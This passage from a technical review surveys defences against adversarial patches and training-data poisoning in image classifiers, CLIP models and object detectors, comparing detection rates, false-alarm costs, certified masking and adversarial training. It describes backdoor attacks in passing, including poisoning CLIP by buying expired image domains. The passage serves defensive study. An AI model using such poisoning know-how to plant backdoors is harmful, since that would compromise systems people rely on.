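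When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a patch, SCR used 30 trusted images per class to find 98.2% of the poisoned images, and it wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones. It therefore flagged roughly 500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. Its average detection rate across all attacks tested was above 99.5% on each of three datasets.

SCR assumes that the attacker targets a single class. If an attacker targeted most classes, none would stand out. The defender could examine every class instead, but when SCR was run this way, it wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images.

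### Poisons that blend in

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every filter must rely on an assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. A common assumption is that poisoned and clean images have clearly different features.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images look normal, have correct labels and never show the trigger. In most tests, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in a class of 800 images, even though the search was limited to the class that contained them and the method could flag 135 images.

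Adap-Blend adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label, and the features of poisoned and clean images stay closer together. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SCR found 98.6% of the poisoned images, while two of the eight other detectors found at most 1%. But in *RPP*, spectral signatures, an older method, still caught 83.6% of Adap-Blend images.

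Poisoned images can also be extremely rare. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.01% of the data, or 100 images in a million, is enough for a nearly perfect attack. Many web datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker can replace images by buying the expired domains that hosted them.

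In CLIP's features, poisoned images have unusually sparse surroundings. One score that measures this is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o)

where d_k is the distance to an image's k-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of image q. If d_k is 0.6 for an image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2, while an image in evenly spaced surroundings scores about 1. With scores of this kind, Huang and colleagues could clean a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also found a backdoor in the original CC3M dataset that apparently nobody had planted, and a public CLIP model had learned it.

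### Filtering foreign images while training runs

Foreign images in the training data have no shared trigger to search for, but a partly trained model can already estimate how familiar each image looks. Peng and colleagues rely on this to sort images into three groups by energy. They train for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on labelled images alone, then repeat the sorting in every epoch after that. An image that looks more familiar than 90% of the labelled images counts as familiar, and the model's prediction becomes its label. An image that looks less familiar than 70% of them counts as an outlier. At the end, they retrain with the final selection.

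The labelled data came from CIFAR-10 and the unlabelled data from Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same classes. Of the images that the method added as familiar, 80% were in fact familiar, compared with 14% for an earlier clustering method. FPR95, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted, fell from 22.8% to 13.1%.

Poorly chosen thresholds can make the model worse than no filtering. With thresholds of 60% and 98% instead of 90% and 70%, the model accepted 87.4% of foreign images, compared with 46.0% for a model trained only on the labelled data.

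This kind of filter would probably not catch planted patches. Once a model has learned a trigger, it confidently assigns images containing it to the attacker's class, so they look familiar. The filter could then add more of these images to the training data under the attacker's label.

### Learning from an unlabelled mix

A deployed model constantly receives new images, most of them familiar and some foreign. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) uses this unlabelled stream as training data. The usual description of the mix is

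P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

where π is the share of foreign images. The method trains the OOD detector to reject as much of the mix as possible, while limiting how many labelled familiar images it may reject.

Suppose the mix has 1,000 images, 100 of them foreign, and the detector may reject at most 5% of the 900 familiar images, or about 45. To reject more images than that in total, it has to pick out foreign ones, although nobody has labelled them. If the mix had only one foreign image, the detector would have almost nothing to learn from.

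Newer methods aim to identify the foreign images in the mix more accurately. *Medix* (2025) uses robust statistics of the model's gradients, and *LoD* (2025) assigns noisy labels to the unlabelled images and compares the resulting losses.

The standard test may be easier than the task in practice. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) trains on 25,000 labelled CIFAR images and uses the other 25,000 to build a mix with 10% foreign images. The test then uses the same kind of foreign image as the mix, such as house numbers. The scores measure how well a detector recognises a kind of foreign image that was already in the mix, but a camera moved to a new place may capture other kinds.

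## What happens after an alarm

When a system flags an image, it can refuse to answer, hand the decision to a person or another sensor, or mask the suspicious region and predict again. The best choice depends on what happens while the system has no answer and on how many of its alarms are false.

### A gate and a car

When a camera at a staffed gate flags a visitor's photograph, the gate can stay shut while a guard checks the visitor's papers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe a checkpoint where people get a lighter inspection if their images raise no alarm and a full inspection otherwise. A false alarm there delays a visitor by a few minutes, and an attacker who triggers an alarm only attracts a guard's attention.

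A moving car has no such safe default. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) suggests that a car that detects a patch could return control to the driver, but this requires an alert driver with time to react. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out that a fully driverless car has nobody to take over, and that an attacker could force such a system to keep refusing. A single sticker beside a busy road might then stop every passing car.

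Masking is the better response for the car when a sticker covers part of a stop sign, because the rest of the sign remains visible. When a pedestrian wears a patch that hides them from the camera's detector, a second sensor is a good alternative, because the patch changes colours but not the distances that a laser scanner measures. If neither method works, the car can slow down and treat that part of the road as occupied while still using the rest of the image.

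Masking is the riskier choice at the gate because a system that masks part of a face and then guesses who it is may admit someone the guard would have stopped.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean frames. In a million frames, the detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 clean frames. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real.

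Catching every attack would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from clean frames. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for one alarm in ten to be real, and to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 clean frames, for half of them to be real.

Whether refusal is practical at a given false positive rate depends on how many images the system processes. A gate that photographs 2,000 visitors a day would have about 100 needless checks at a 5% false positive rate and 10 at 0.5%, which a guard could manage. A car that analyses ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. To limit needless handovers to one per 100 hours of driving, the rate would have to be about 0.00003%.

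The car could wait for three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would reduce a 5% false alarm rate to 0.0125%. In practice the reduction would be much smaller, because successive frames look alike and a poster that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause them in several.

A second check of a different kind helps more. If a second sensor confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 90 real and 500 false alarms remain from the million frames. The share of alarms that are real rises from 0.2% to 15%, provided the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

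### Choosing a threshold

*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) gives the reject class a fixed score, which serves as the threshold. Raising the threshold prevents more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. The designer can set it using only clean images, by choosing what share of them the system may reject. One illustration in *FADER* uses 10%, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose about 5% for their verifier, but both rates are far too high for the car.

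The right threshold depends on the costs. Refusing is worthwhile if

(probability that the answer is wrong) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of a refusal)

In the example with a million frames, the system raises 527 alarms for every attack it catches. If a guard checks each alarm, the checks are worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than 527 checks. This might be true at the gate of a power station but not at the entrance to a car park.

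### What false alarms cost when the system masks

A defence that masks and predicts again never has to refuse an input, so its false alarms are easy to overlook. Jing and colleagues measured them on photographs of pedestrians wearing patches. They counted an image as having a false positive if the wrongly masked area was more than a tenth of the correctly masked area. The table shows their results for a naturalistic patch that looks like a flower, which counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. SATED is their own defence.

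| Defence | Patches found (%) | Images with a false positive (%) | Masked pixels outside the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Jedi | 5.2 | 14.6 | 80.1 |
| PAD | 55.2 | 87.5 | 61.5 |
| NutNet | 85.4 | 99.7 | 63.6 |
| SATED | 84.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The image count is strict, since a mask that extends 2.5 pixels too far on each side of a 100-pixel square already counts as a false positive. But almost two thirds of the pixels NutNet masked lay outside the patch, so its errors were not limited to the edges. Every image in this test contained a patch, so the figures do not show how often the defences mask something in a clean image.

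Such damage hardly shows up in the usual test on clean images. With NutNet in place, the average precision of the object detector Faster R-CNN fell only from 97.1% to 97.0%, although the score of another detector, DETR, fell from 94.8% to 90.8%. A detector can often still find the people in a picture when a mask hides a face or a shop window. Jing and colleagues found that existing defences had removed both, so a gate camera should keep the original image for the guard.

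Masking can also do more harm than the patch. With Faster R-CNN, NutNet lowered average precision under 8 of the 11 attacks that Jing and colleagues tried. Under the flower attack, average precision fell from 79.7% to 72.8%, although NutNet found most of the patches.

To reduce false positives, SATED uses a vision-language model to find regions that seem added to the scene and check whether the content of each one fits its surroundings. A second model outlines the regions that don't fit, and an image generator fills them in. On clean images, SATED changed the average precision of each of the three object detectors by at most half a point. However, it runs three large models, which is probably too slow for a moving car.

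### Certified detection

Unlike the defences in the table, a certified defence is guaranteed to stop new patches up to a stated size on some images. The main method is to mask each possible patch location in turn. One of the masks must cover the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the classifier's answer on that masked image.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, use this to detect attacks. For a 28 by 28 pixel image and patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels, the procedure is:

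1. Cover a 7 by 7 square of the image with grey and classify the result. Repeat this for all 22 × 22 = 484 positions of the square.
2. Arrange the 484 answers in a grid and examine every 3 by 3 block. A block votes for a class if all nine answers agree, and abstains otherwise.
3. If all the votes are for one class, return that class. If they are for two or more classes, raise an alarm.

The grey square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, so it hides the patch completely in nine neighbouring positions. The model's predictions at those positions form a block that the attacker cannot change.

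Suppose every block votes for "7" on the clean image. After the attack, the block that hides the patch still votes for "7". If the attacker makes any other block vote for "1", the votes conflict and the system raises an alarm. If no block votes for another class, the system answers "7". The attacker fails in both cases, even with full knowledge of the defence. But if one block abstains on the clean image, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker might place the patch where that block hides it.

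In the full version, a block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, ignoring the lowest of the nine values, exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more votes, which certifies more images but also causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, one setting had 92.4% clean accuracy and certified 43.8% of images. A lower threshold certified 77.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.8%. McCoyd and colleagues count an alarm on a clean image as an error, and false alarms probably account for most of this drop.

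Running a classifier hundreds of times per image is slow. PatchGuard++ instead extracts the image's features once and masks those. It uses a network in which each feature depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a limited number of features. The mask must be

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features wide, where p is the patch's width, r is the width of the region each feature depends on, and s is the distance between neighbouring regions. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, w is 8. The system raises an alarm if any masked prediction has a confidence above a threshold and disagrees with the original answer.

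Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++. But PatchGuard++ uses a network with a small receptive field, which makes it a weaker classifier. On ImageNet, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%.

### Certifying by raising more alarms

Masking pixels works much better with a modern vision transformer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, raising an alarm at any disagreement certified 69.3% of images, but it also raised an alarm on 16.0% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly.

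HiCert also raises an alarm if any masked prediction has low confidence. It can therefore certify images on which some masked predictions are wrong, as long as those predictions have low confidence. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a stop sign "yield". On the masked image that hides the patch, the classifier either predicts "stop", which conflicts with "yield", or makes a wrong prediction with low confidence. HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

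With a confidence threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified detection on 82.0% of images, close to the classifier's clean accuracy of 82.5%. This was higher than the other methods' results, but HiCert also raised an alarm on 48.6% of correctly labelled clean images. At a threshold of 0.9, it certified 82.4% of images and raised an alarm on 83.4% of the correctly labelled clean ones. Certified detection scores mean little without the false alarm rate, because a system that raised an alarm on every image would miss no attacks.

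HiCert could still be useful at a checkpoint that now inspects everyone fully. If the ImageNet figures held there, about 43% of people would pass with a lighter inspection. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert's answers were correct for 97.5% of the clean images that raised no alarm, compared with 91.3% for the simpler method.

### Certified recovery on a small grid

For a self-driving car, the correct prediction matters more than an alarm. One round of masking shows that the model's predictions disagree but not which one is right. The majority may be wrong, because most masks leave the patch visible. Trusting the minority would also fail, since a mask on a clean image may hide the object.

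PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second mask. For example, a 6-by-6-pixel image of a stop sign might contain a 2-by-2-pixel patch. Along each side, the masks are three pixels wide and cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. A patch on pixels 1–2 or 2–3 fits inside the first mask, one on 3–4 or 4–5 inside the second, and one on 5–6 inside the third. Combining the three horizontal and three vertical positions gives nine square masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch in any of its 25 possible positions.

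To certify the clean image, the defender applies every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which produces 45 masked images. The guarantee holds if the classifier labels all of them "stop".

Now an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner. Only the top left mask hides it completely, so the classifier must answer "stop" on that masked image. In the worst case, the attacker controls the answers on the other eight. There are three possibilities:

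- **All nine answers agree.** The shared answer must be "stop", because the top left mask gives "stop". PatchCleanser returns it.
- **Most answers are "yield".** PatchCleanser takes each mask that disagrees with the majority and adds every second mask in turn. With the top left mask in place, the patch is gone, so all nine answers are "stop" and PatchCleanser returns "stop". If another mask gave "speed limit", adding the top left mask to it would bring back "stop". The answers for that mask would not all agree, so PatchCleanser would discard it.
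- **Most answers are "stop", but some are "yield".** PatchCleanser examines the masks that gave "yield". For each one, adding the top left mask produces "stop", so it discards them all and returns the majority answer, "stop".

The same argument works for every other position, because some mask always hides the patch. The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it.

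### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. A patch three pixels wide on pixels 2–4 would not fit inside any of the masks in the example, and the proof would fail. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, PatchCleanser spaces the masks s pixels apart and makes them m pixels wide:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

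For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, k = 6 gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. Each mask has four times the area of the patch, and the classifier must recognise the object with any two of them in place.

The basic version also assumes a single square patch. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image. Allowing any rectangle of up to that area required masks of six shapes and reduced the certified share to 49.8%. To protect against two patches, each mask must be a pair of masks, and certification has to test combinations of four. The certified share was 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%.

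The proof also requires a classifier that is accurate on masked images. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes training on difficult masks instead of random ones. For each training image, the method finds the mask that increases the classifier's error most, then the second mask that adds the most further error. With 36 masks, this takes 71 predictions instead of the 666 needed to test every pair. This training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch covering 3% of the image.

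### What the guarantee costs

PatchCleanser only slightly reduces accuracy on images without a patch. On ImageNet, its accuracy on these images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended vision transformer. It certified 62.1% of images as robust to a patch covering 2% of the image.

PatchCleanser's larger drawback is that it is slow. It needs 36 predictions if all the answers agree, and each disagreeing mask adds another round. It took about 0.67 seconds per image on average, long enough for a car at 80 km/h to travel 15 metres. Using fewer, larger masks reduced the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Running the predictions in parallel on several processors could shorten the delay.

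Recovery is not always harder to certify than detection. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports, a detection method, with the same masks and classifier as their own recovery method. Minority Reports certified 74.3% of images at its best setting, but at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified about 60%.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for images with one label. The table compares PatchCleanser with later results. "Correct without an alarm" refers to clean images. All rows except the last use ImageNet with a 2% patch, but the classifiers differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

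| Defence | Goal | Correct without an alarm (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at any disagreement | Detection | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| HiCert (2025) | Detection | 42.4 | 82.0 |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Recovery | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask (2025) | Recovery | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| MRCert (2026) | Recovery | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training (2026), traffic signs, 2.4% patch | Recovery | 93.7 | 60.0 |

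*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recovery score. The method uses a single round of masks, placed so that six of them each hide the patch wherever it is. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

The theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this voting rule returns the right class. Suppose that the six masks that hide the patch give "stop", one other mask also gives "stop", and the rest give "yield". "Stop" appears seven times, so CertMask returns "yield". The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower limit, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The single round does not necessarily take less computation either. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, a 2% patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 different masked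 images in PatchCleanser's full test.

Traffic signs are harder to certify than their high clean accuracy suggests. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of German signs. A mask in the centre can hide the digits, which are the only difference between a 30 and an 80 speed limit sign. With a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a single mask at the border and 50% to 59% with one over the centre.

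Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised the certified share to 60.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.2% for the normal classifier without a defence to 93.7% for the new one with PatchCleanser. Against actual patches, PatchCleanser slightly reduced the normal classifier's accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, accuracy was 85.7%. These attacks targeted the undefended classifier, so only the certified figure covers an attacker who knows the defence.

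Another limit of PatchCleanser's certificate is that it applies only to clean test images with known labels. An operator wants to know whether the answer for the current image is safe, and that image may already contain a patch. If a patch has fooled the classifier, checking whether every masked answer matches the original answer cannot certify the image, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer, which differs from the original.

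*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using up to four masks and separate tests for clean and patched images. It returned a correct, certified answer for 35.1% of the ImageNet images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image, MRCert's share was 24.8%. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each, which is fast enough for a gate but too slow for a moving car.

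## Measured robustness and the comparison with adversarial training

Papers that propose a defence usually test it on their own choice of patches and images, so their scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 defences, using only photographs of pedestrians. Most of these defences find the patch and cover it. The main alternative is adversarial training, which teaches the object detector to find the pedestrian with the patch still in view.

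### The benchmark

The main test used photographs from APDE, Zheng and colleagues' patch collection, with a patch on every person. The patches came from the eight hiding attacks run against all 11 object detectors. Each patch was optimised against the object detector but not against the defence, so all the scores in this table are non-adaptive. The table leaves out two certified defences, which were tested separately. Among the defences in the table, LGS looks for abrupt brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and DIFFender uses an image generator to find patches and paint over them.

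| Defence | Mean AP under attack (%) | Lowest AP (%) | AP on clean images (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | 32.1 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 |
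| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12.2 |

Each defence's lowest AP comes from its worst combination of attack and object detector. NutNet's advantage is clearest on this measure, since the top three defences are within 0.6 points of each other on average. Of the three, NAPGuard had the highest mean AP on five object detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, NutNet came second to last and also lowered AP on clean images by 8.4 points.

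The gap between 30.7% and 76.5% probably overstates the average benefit. Zheng and colleagues give separate results for five of the eight attacks, and the undefended AP averages 51.9% across those five. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4%, so the 30.7% looks like an average over the strongest attack on each object detector. Averaging each defence's worst result per object detector gives a fairer comparison: 69.3% for NutNet, 66.1% for PAD, 64.7% for NAPGuard, 48.2% for Ad-YOLO and 41.5% for SAC.

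Zheng and colleagues also tested one appearing attack, a patch that object detectors mistake for a person. PAD and NutNet eliminated these false detections on all six detectors, and NAPGuard left an AP of about 1% at most. Ad-YOLO labelled the patch "person" and made the problem worse on five of the six.

### Why the best locator is not the best defence

To measure how well a defence locates a patch, Zheng and colleagues compare its mask with the true patch region:

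overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patch pixels the mask covers, FP is the number of other pixels it covers, and FN is the number of patch pixels it misses.

Suppose a man wears a patch of 100 by 100 pixels on his chest, and the object detector draws a box only if its confidence is above 0.5. One defence masks 9,000 of the 10,000 patch pixels and nothing else, so its overlap is 90%. The strip it misses is 10 pixels wide, which is enough to keep the detector's confidence at 0.4, so the man stays undetected. Another defence masks the whole patch and 15,000 pixels of wall and pavement. Its overlap is only 10,000/25,000, or 40%, but the man's head and legs are still visible, so the confidence rises to 0.7 and the detector finds him.

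The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored less AP for large patches. This may be because even a perfect mask cannot recover what the patch hides.

The results for single attacks show the same mismatch. Under the naturalistic attack DM-NAP, NAPGuard had an overlap of 35%, compared with 19% for PAD and 13% for NutNet, but its AP was only 74.0%, while PAD and NutNet were both above 80%. Locating the patch accurately can still help. Under T-SEA, an ordinary attack, NAPGuard beat NutNet in both overlap (77% to 18%) and AP (79.2% to 68.0%).

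The choice of replacement for the patch made little difference. A black fill worked slightly better than a grey one, and filling the region from its surroundings helped some defences and hurt others. The slow image generators that some defences use for this step may therefore not be worth the extra time, at least for detecting pedestrians.

### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of up to nine metres, from various angles and under five levels of light. The attacks were weaker in brighter light and at greater distances, and AP rose from 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

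Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too, apart from PAD, which masked people by mistake. The test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch, spread over all these conditions. That is enough to show trends but not to rank defences with similar scores.

### Two certified defences

The two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, need limits on the number and size of patches, so Zheng and colleagues compared them with the other defences in a restricted test. With one T-SEA patch and the object detector Faster R-CNN, ObjectSeeker had an AP of 71.5% and DetectorGuard 70.6%. Both did better than SAC (67.4%) but much worse than NutNet (86.1%), NAPGuard (85.9%) and PAD (84.7%).

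Adding a second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 for NutNet. But ObjectSeeker checks every possible patch location, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, and neither certified defence has a result for three patches.

This comparison does not test the main benefit of a certificate, protection against attackers who know the defence. The T-SEA attack was not adapted to any of the defences, and an attacker who knew about NutNet might remove its advantage. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many images ObjectSeeker can certify.

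### Training the model to ignore the patch

Adversarial training changes the object detector itself. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ · M; θ), y ) ]

where f is the object detector with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct boxes and labels, and L is the loss. The mask M limits the perturbation δ to the patch region. As in the training of MaskNet, the inner maximisation looks for the most harmful patch and the outer minimisation reduces that harm, but here the weights belong to the object detector rather than to a separate masking network.

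The simplest version of adversarial training adds a fixed set of patched images to the training data. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes how the attacker can then make a new patch against the hardened model, the defender can train on that patch, and the cycle can repeat. The inner maximisation builds this cycle into training, but it requires new patches at every step. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues called conventional adversarial training infeasible for patches, because a patch has too many possible positions and takes too long to make. They also warned that training on patched images could lower accuracy on clean ones.

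### Vax-a-Net

In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) reduced the computing time by training a second network to produce the patches. This generator takes random noise and a target class and outputs a patch in less than a second, whereas ordinary optimisation takes several minutes. They first trained the generator against a fixed image classifier until about 80% of its patches worked. They then updated the generator and the classifier in turn on every batch of images.

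The classifier's loss is

L = E[ J(f(x_p), y) + J(f(x), y) + 2 J(f(w), c) ]

where J is the cross-entropy loss, x_p is the image x with a patch aimed at class c, and w is a real photograph of class c. The first two terms reward the correct label with and without the patch. The third keeps the classifier from taking a shortcut. If every patch tries to produce the answer "toaster", a classifier could resist them all by never answering "toaster", even for a real one.

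Gittings and colleagues tested the classifier VGG-19 against patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, which they had not used in training. When the patches covered 10% of the image, the defence raised accuracy from 4.1% to 64.2% in the non-adaptive test, which used patches made for the undefended classifier. In the adaptive test, which used patches made for the defended classifier, accuracy was 41.0%. When the patches covered 25% of the image, accuracy was 49.5% in the non-adaptive test and 14.7% in the adaptive test.

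Even when the defended classifier was wrong, it seldom gave the attacker's answer. In the adaptive test, the 10% patches produced the target class in 5.3% of images, compared with 91.0% for the undefended classifier. In a test with 126 photographs of a printed "potpie" patch, the undefended classifier gave the attacker's answer for 84 photographs and the correct answer for 9. The defended classifier gave the attacker's answer for 5, the correct answer for 71, and other wrong answers for the remaining 50.

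### PBCAT

The inner maximisation takes more computation in object detection because one image can contain many people, each with a patch. Suppose an image shows five people, and an earlier method takes ten steps to make a patch and tries four positions at each step. The formula in the appendix to *PBCAT* (2025) gives 5 × 10 × (1 + 4) = 250 passes through the network that the method would need to update the model once.

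Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, reduce this to a single pass, however many people there are. They prepare each training image as follows:

1. Give each object in the image a 50% chance of carrying a patch, and choose a random square inside its box. A fixed position would let the model work out where the box is from the patch.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the 32 where changing the pixels would affect the loss most.
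3. Change the pixels in these 32 squares by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255.
4. Add faint noise of at most 4 on the same scale to the whole image.

A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the model's weights, so one calculation both strengthens the attack and updates the model. Training reuses each batch eight times, and the perturbation carries over from one round to the next.

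Li and colleagues tested three attacks. AdvPatch makes ordinary patches. AdvTexture and AdvCaT make adversarial textures, which cover a person's clothes completely, and AdvCaT's textures look like camouflage. All three attacks were adaptive, meaning they were optimised against both the defence and the object detector. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN in percent.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
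|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Feature norm clipping | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Under AdvTexture, PBCAT scored 29.7 points higher than the earlier adversarial training on faint noise. It scored 54.2 points higher than feature norm clipping, the best defence without adversarial training, which scored 6.0%.

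The faint noise was essential. A model trained on square patches alone had an AP of 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended model. Adding faint noise raised it to 72.8%, and then choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. Under AdvTexture, the same three versions scored 1.6%, 24.9% and 63.3% (the main results give 60.2% for the last). Making the training patches much larger did not help with textures and lowered AP under AdvPatch. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the model has little left to learn from, whereas faint noise covers everything but leaves the object recognisable.

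The benefit was less consistent on other object detectors. PBCAT raised FCOS's AP only from 53.9% to 58.0% under AdvPatch, but by 55 points under AdvTexture. DN-DETR reached 56.3% under AdvPatch but 16.8% under AdvTexture.

### Finding patches by their contrast

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine adversarial training with a method that suppresses the patch. Their defence, ASD, uses a wavelet transform to measure local contrast at several scales. It divides a grey version of the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If a block has values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, ASD computes

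- h = (b + d − a − c)/2
- v = (c + d − a − b)/2
- g = (a + d − b − c)/2

and combines them into the strength √(h² + v² + g²). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a block from a plain shirt might have the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52, which give a strength of 0.02. A block from a patch might have 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.71. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs regions where the result exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the calculation on coarser versions of the image, with higher thresholds, to catch larger blobs of colour.

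At coarse scales, the outline of a small, distant person also counts as strong contrast, so ASD might blur the whole person. ASD therefore runs the object detector four times, on the original image and on versions processed to three different depths, and merges the bounding boxes.

An attacker who knows the threshold can make a low-contrast patch. This reduced the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ASD to 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an object detector trained on faint noise, which should resist patterns too weak for ASD to notice. These are the AP scores in percent under adaptive attacks, including AdvTshirt, a larger patch on moving cloth:

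| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ASD alone | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training alone | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Both | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The combination did far better than either part alone, except under AdvTshirt, where ASD accounted for nearly all of the robustness. It scored about ten points higher than PBCAT under AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and about two points lower under AdvCaT. The two papers' results for the same baselines differ by less than two points, so the comparison is reasonable. On YOLOv8, however, the combination averaged only 4.7 points more than adversarial training with LGS.

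The theoretical argument for combining them is weaker than the test results. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces only small wavelet values. It does not follow, as they conclude, that an attacker who keeps the wavelet values small can make only small changes to the pixels. Painting a white shirt a uniform dark grey changes every pixel a lot but leaves the wavelet values inside the shirt at zero. The proof does not rule out such low-contrast patterns, though the tests suggest that they do little harm to the hardened object detector.

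### Accuracy and cost

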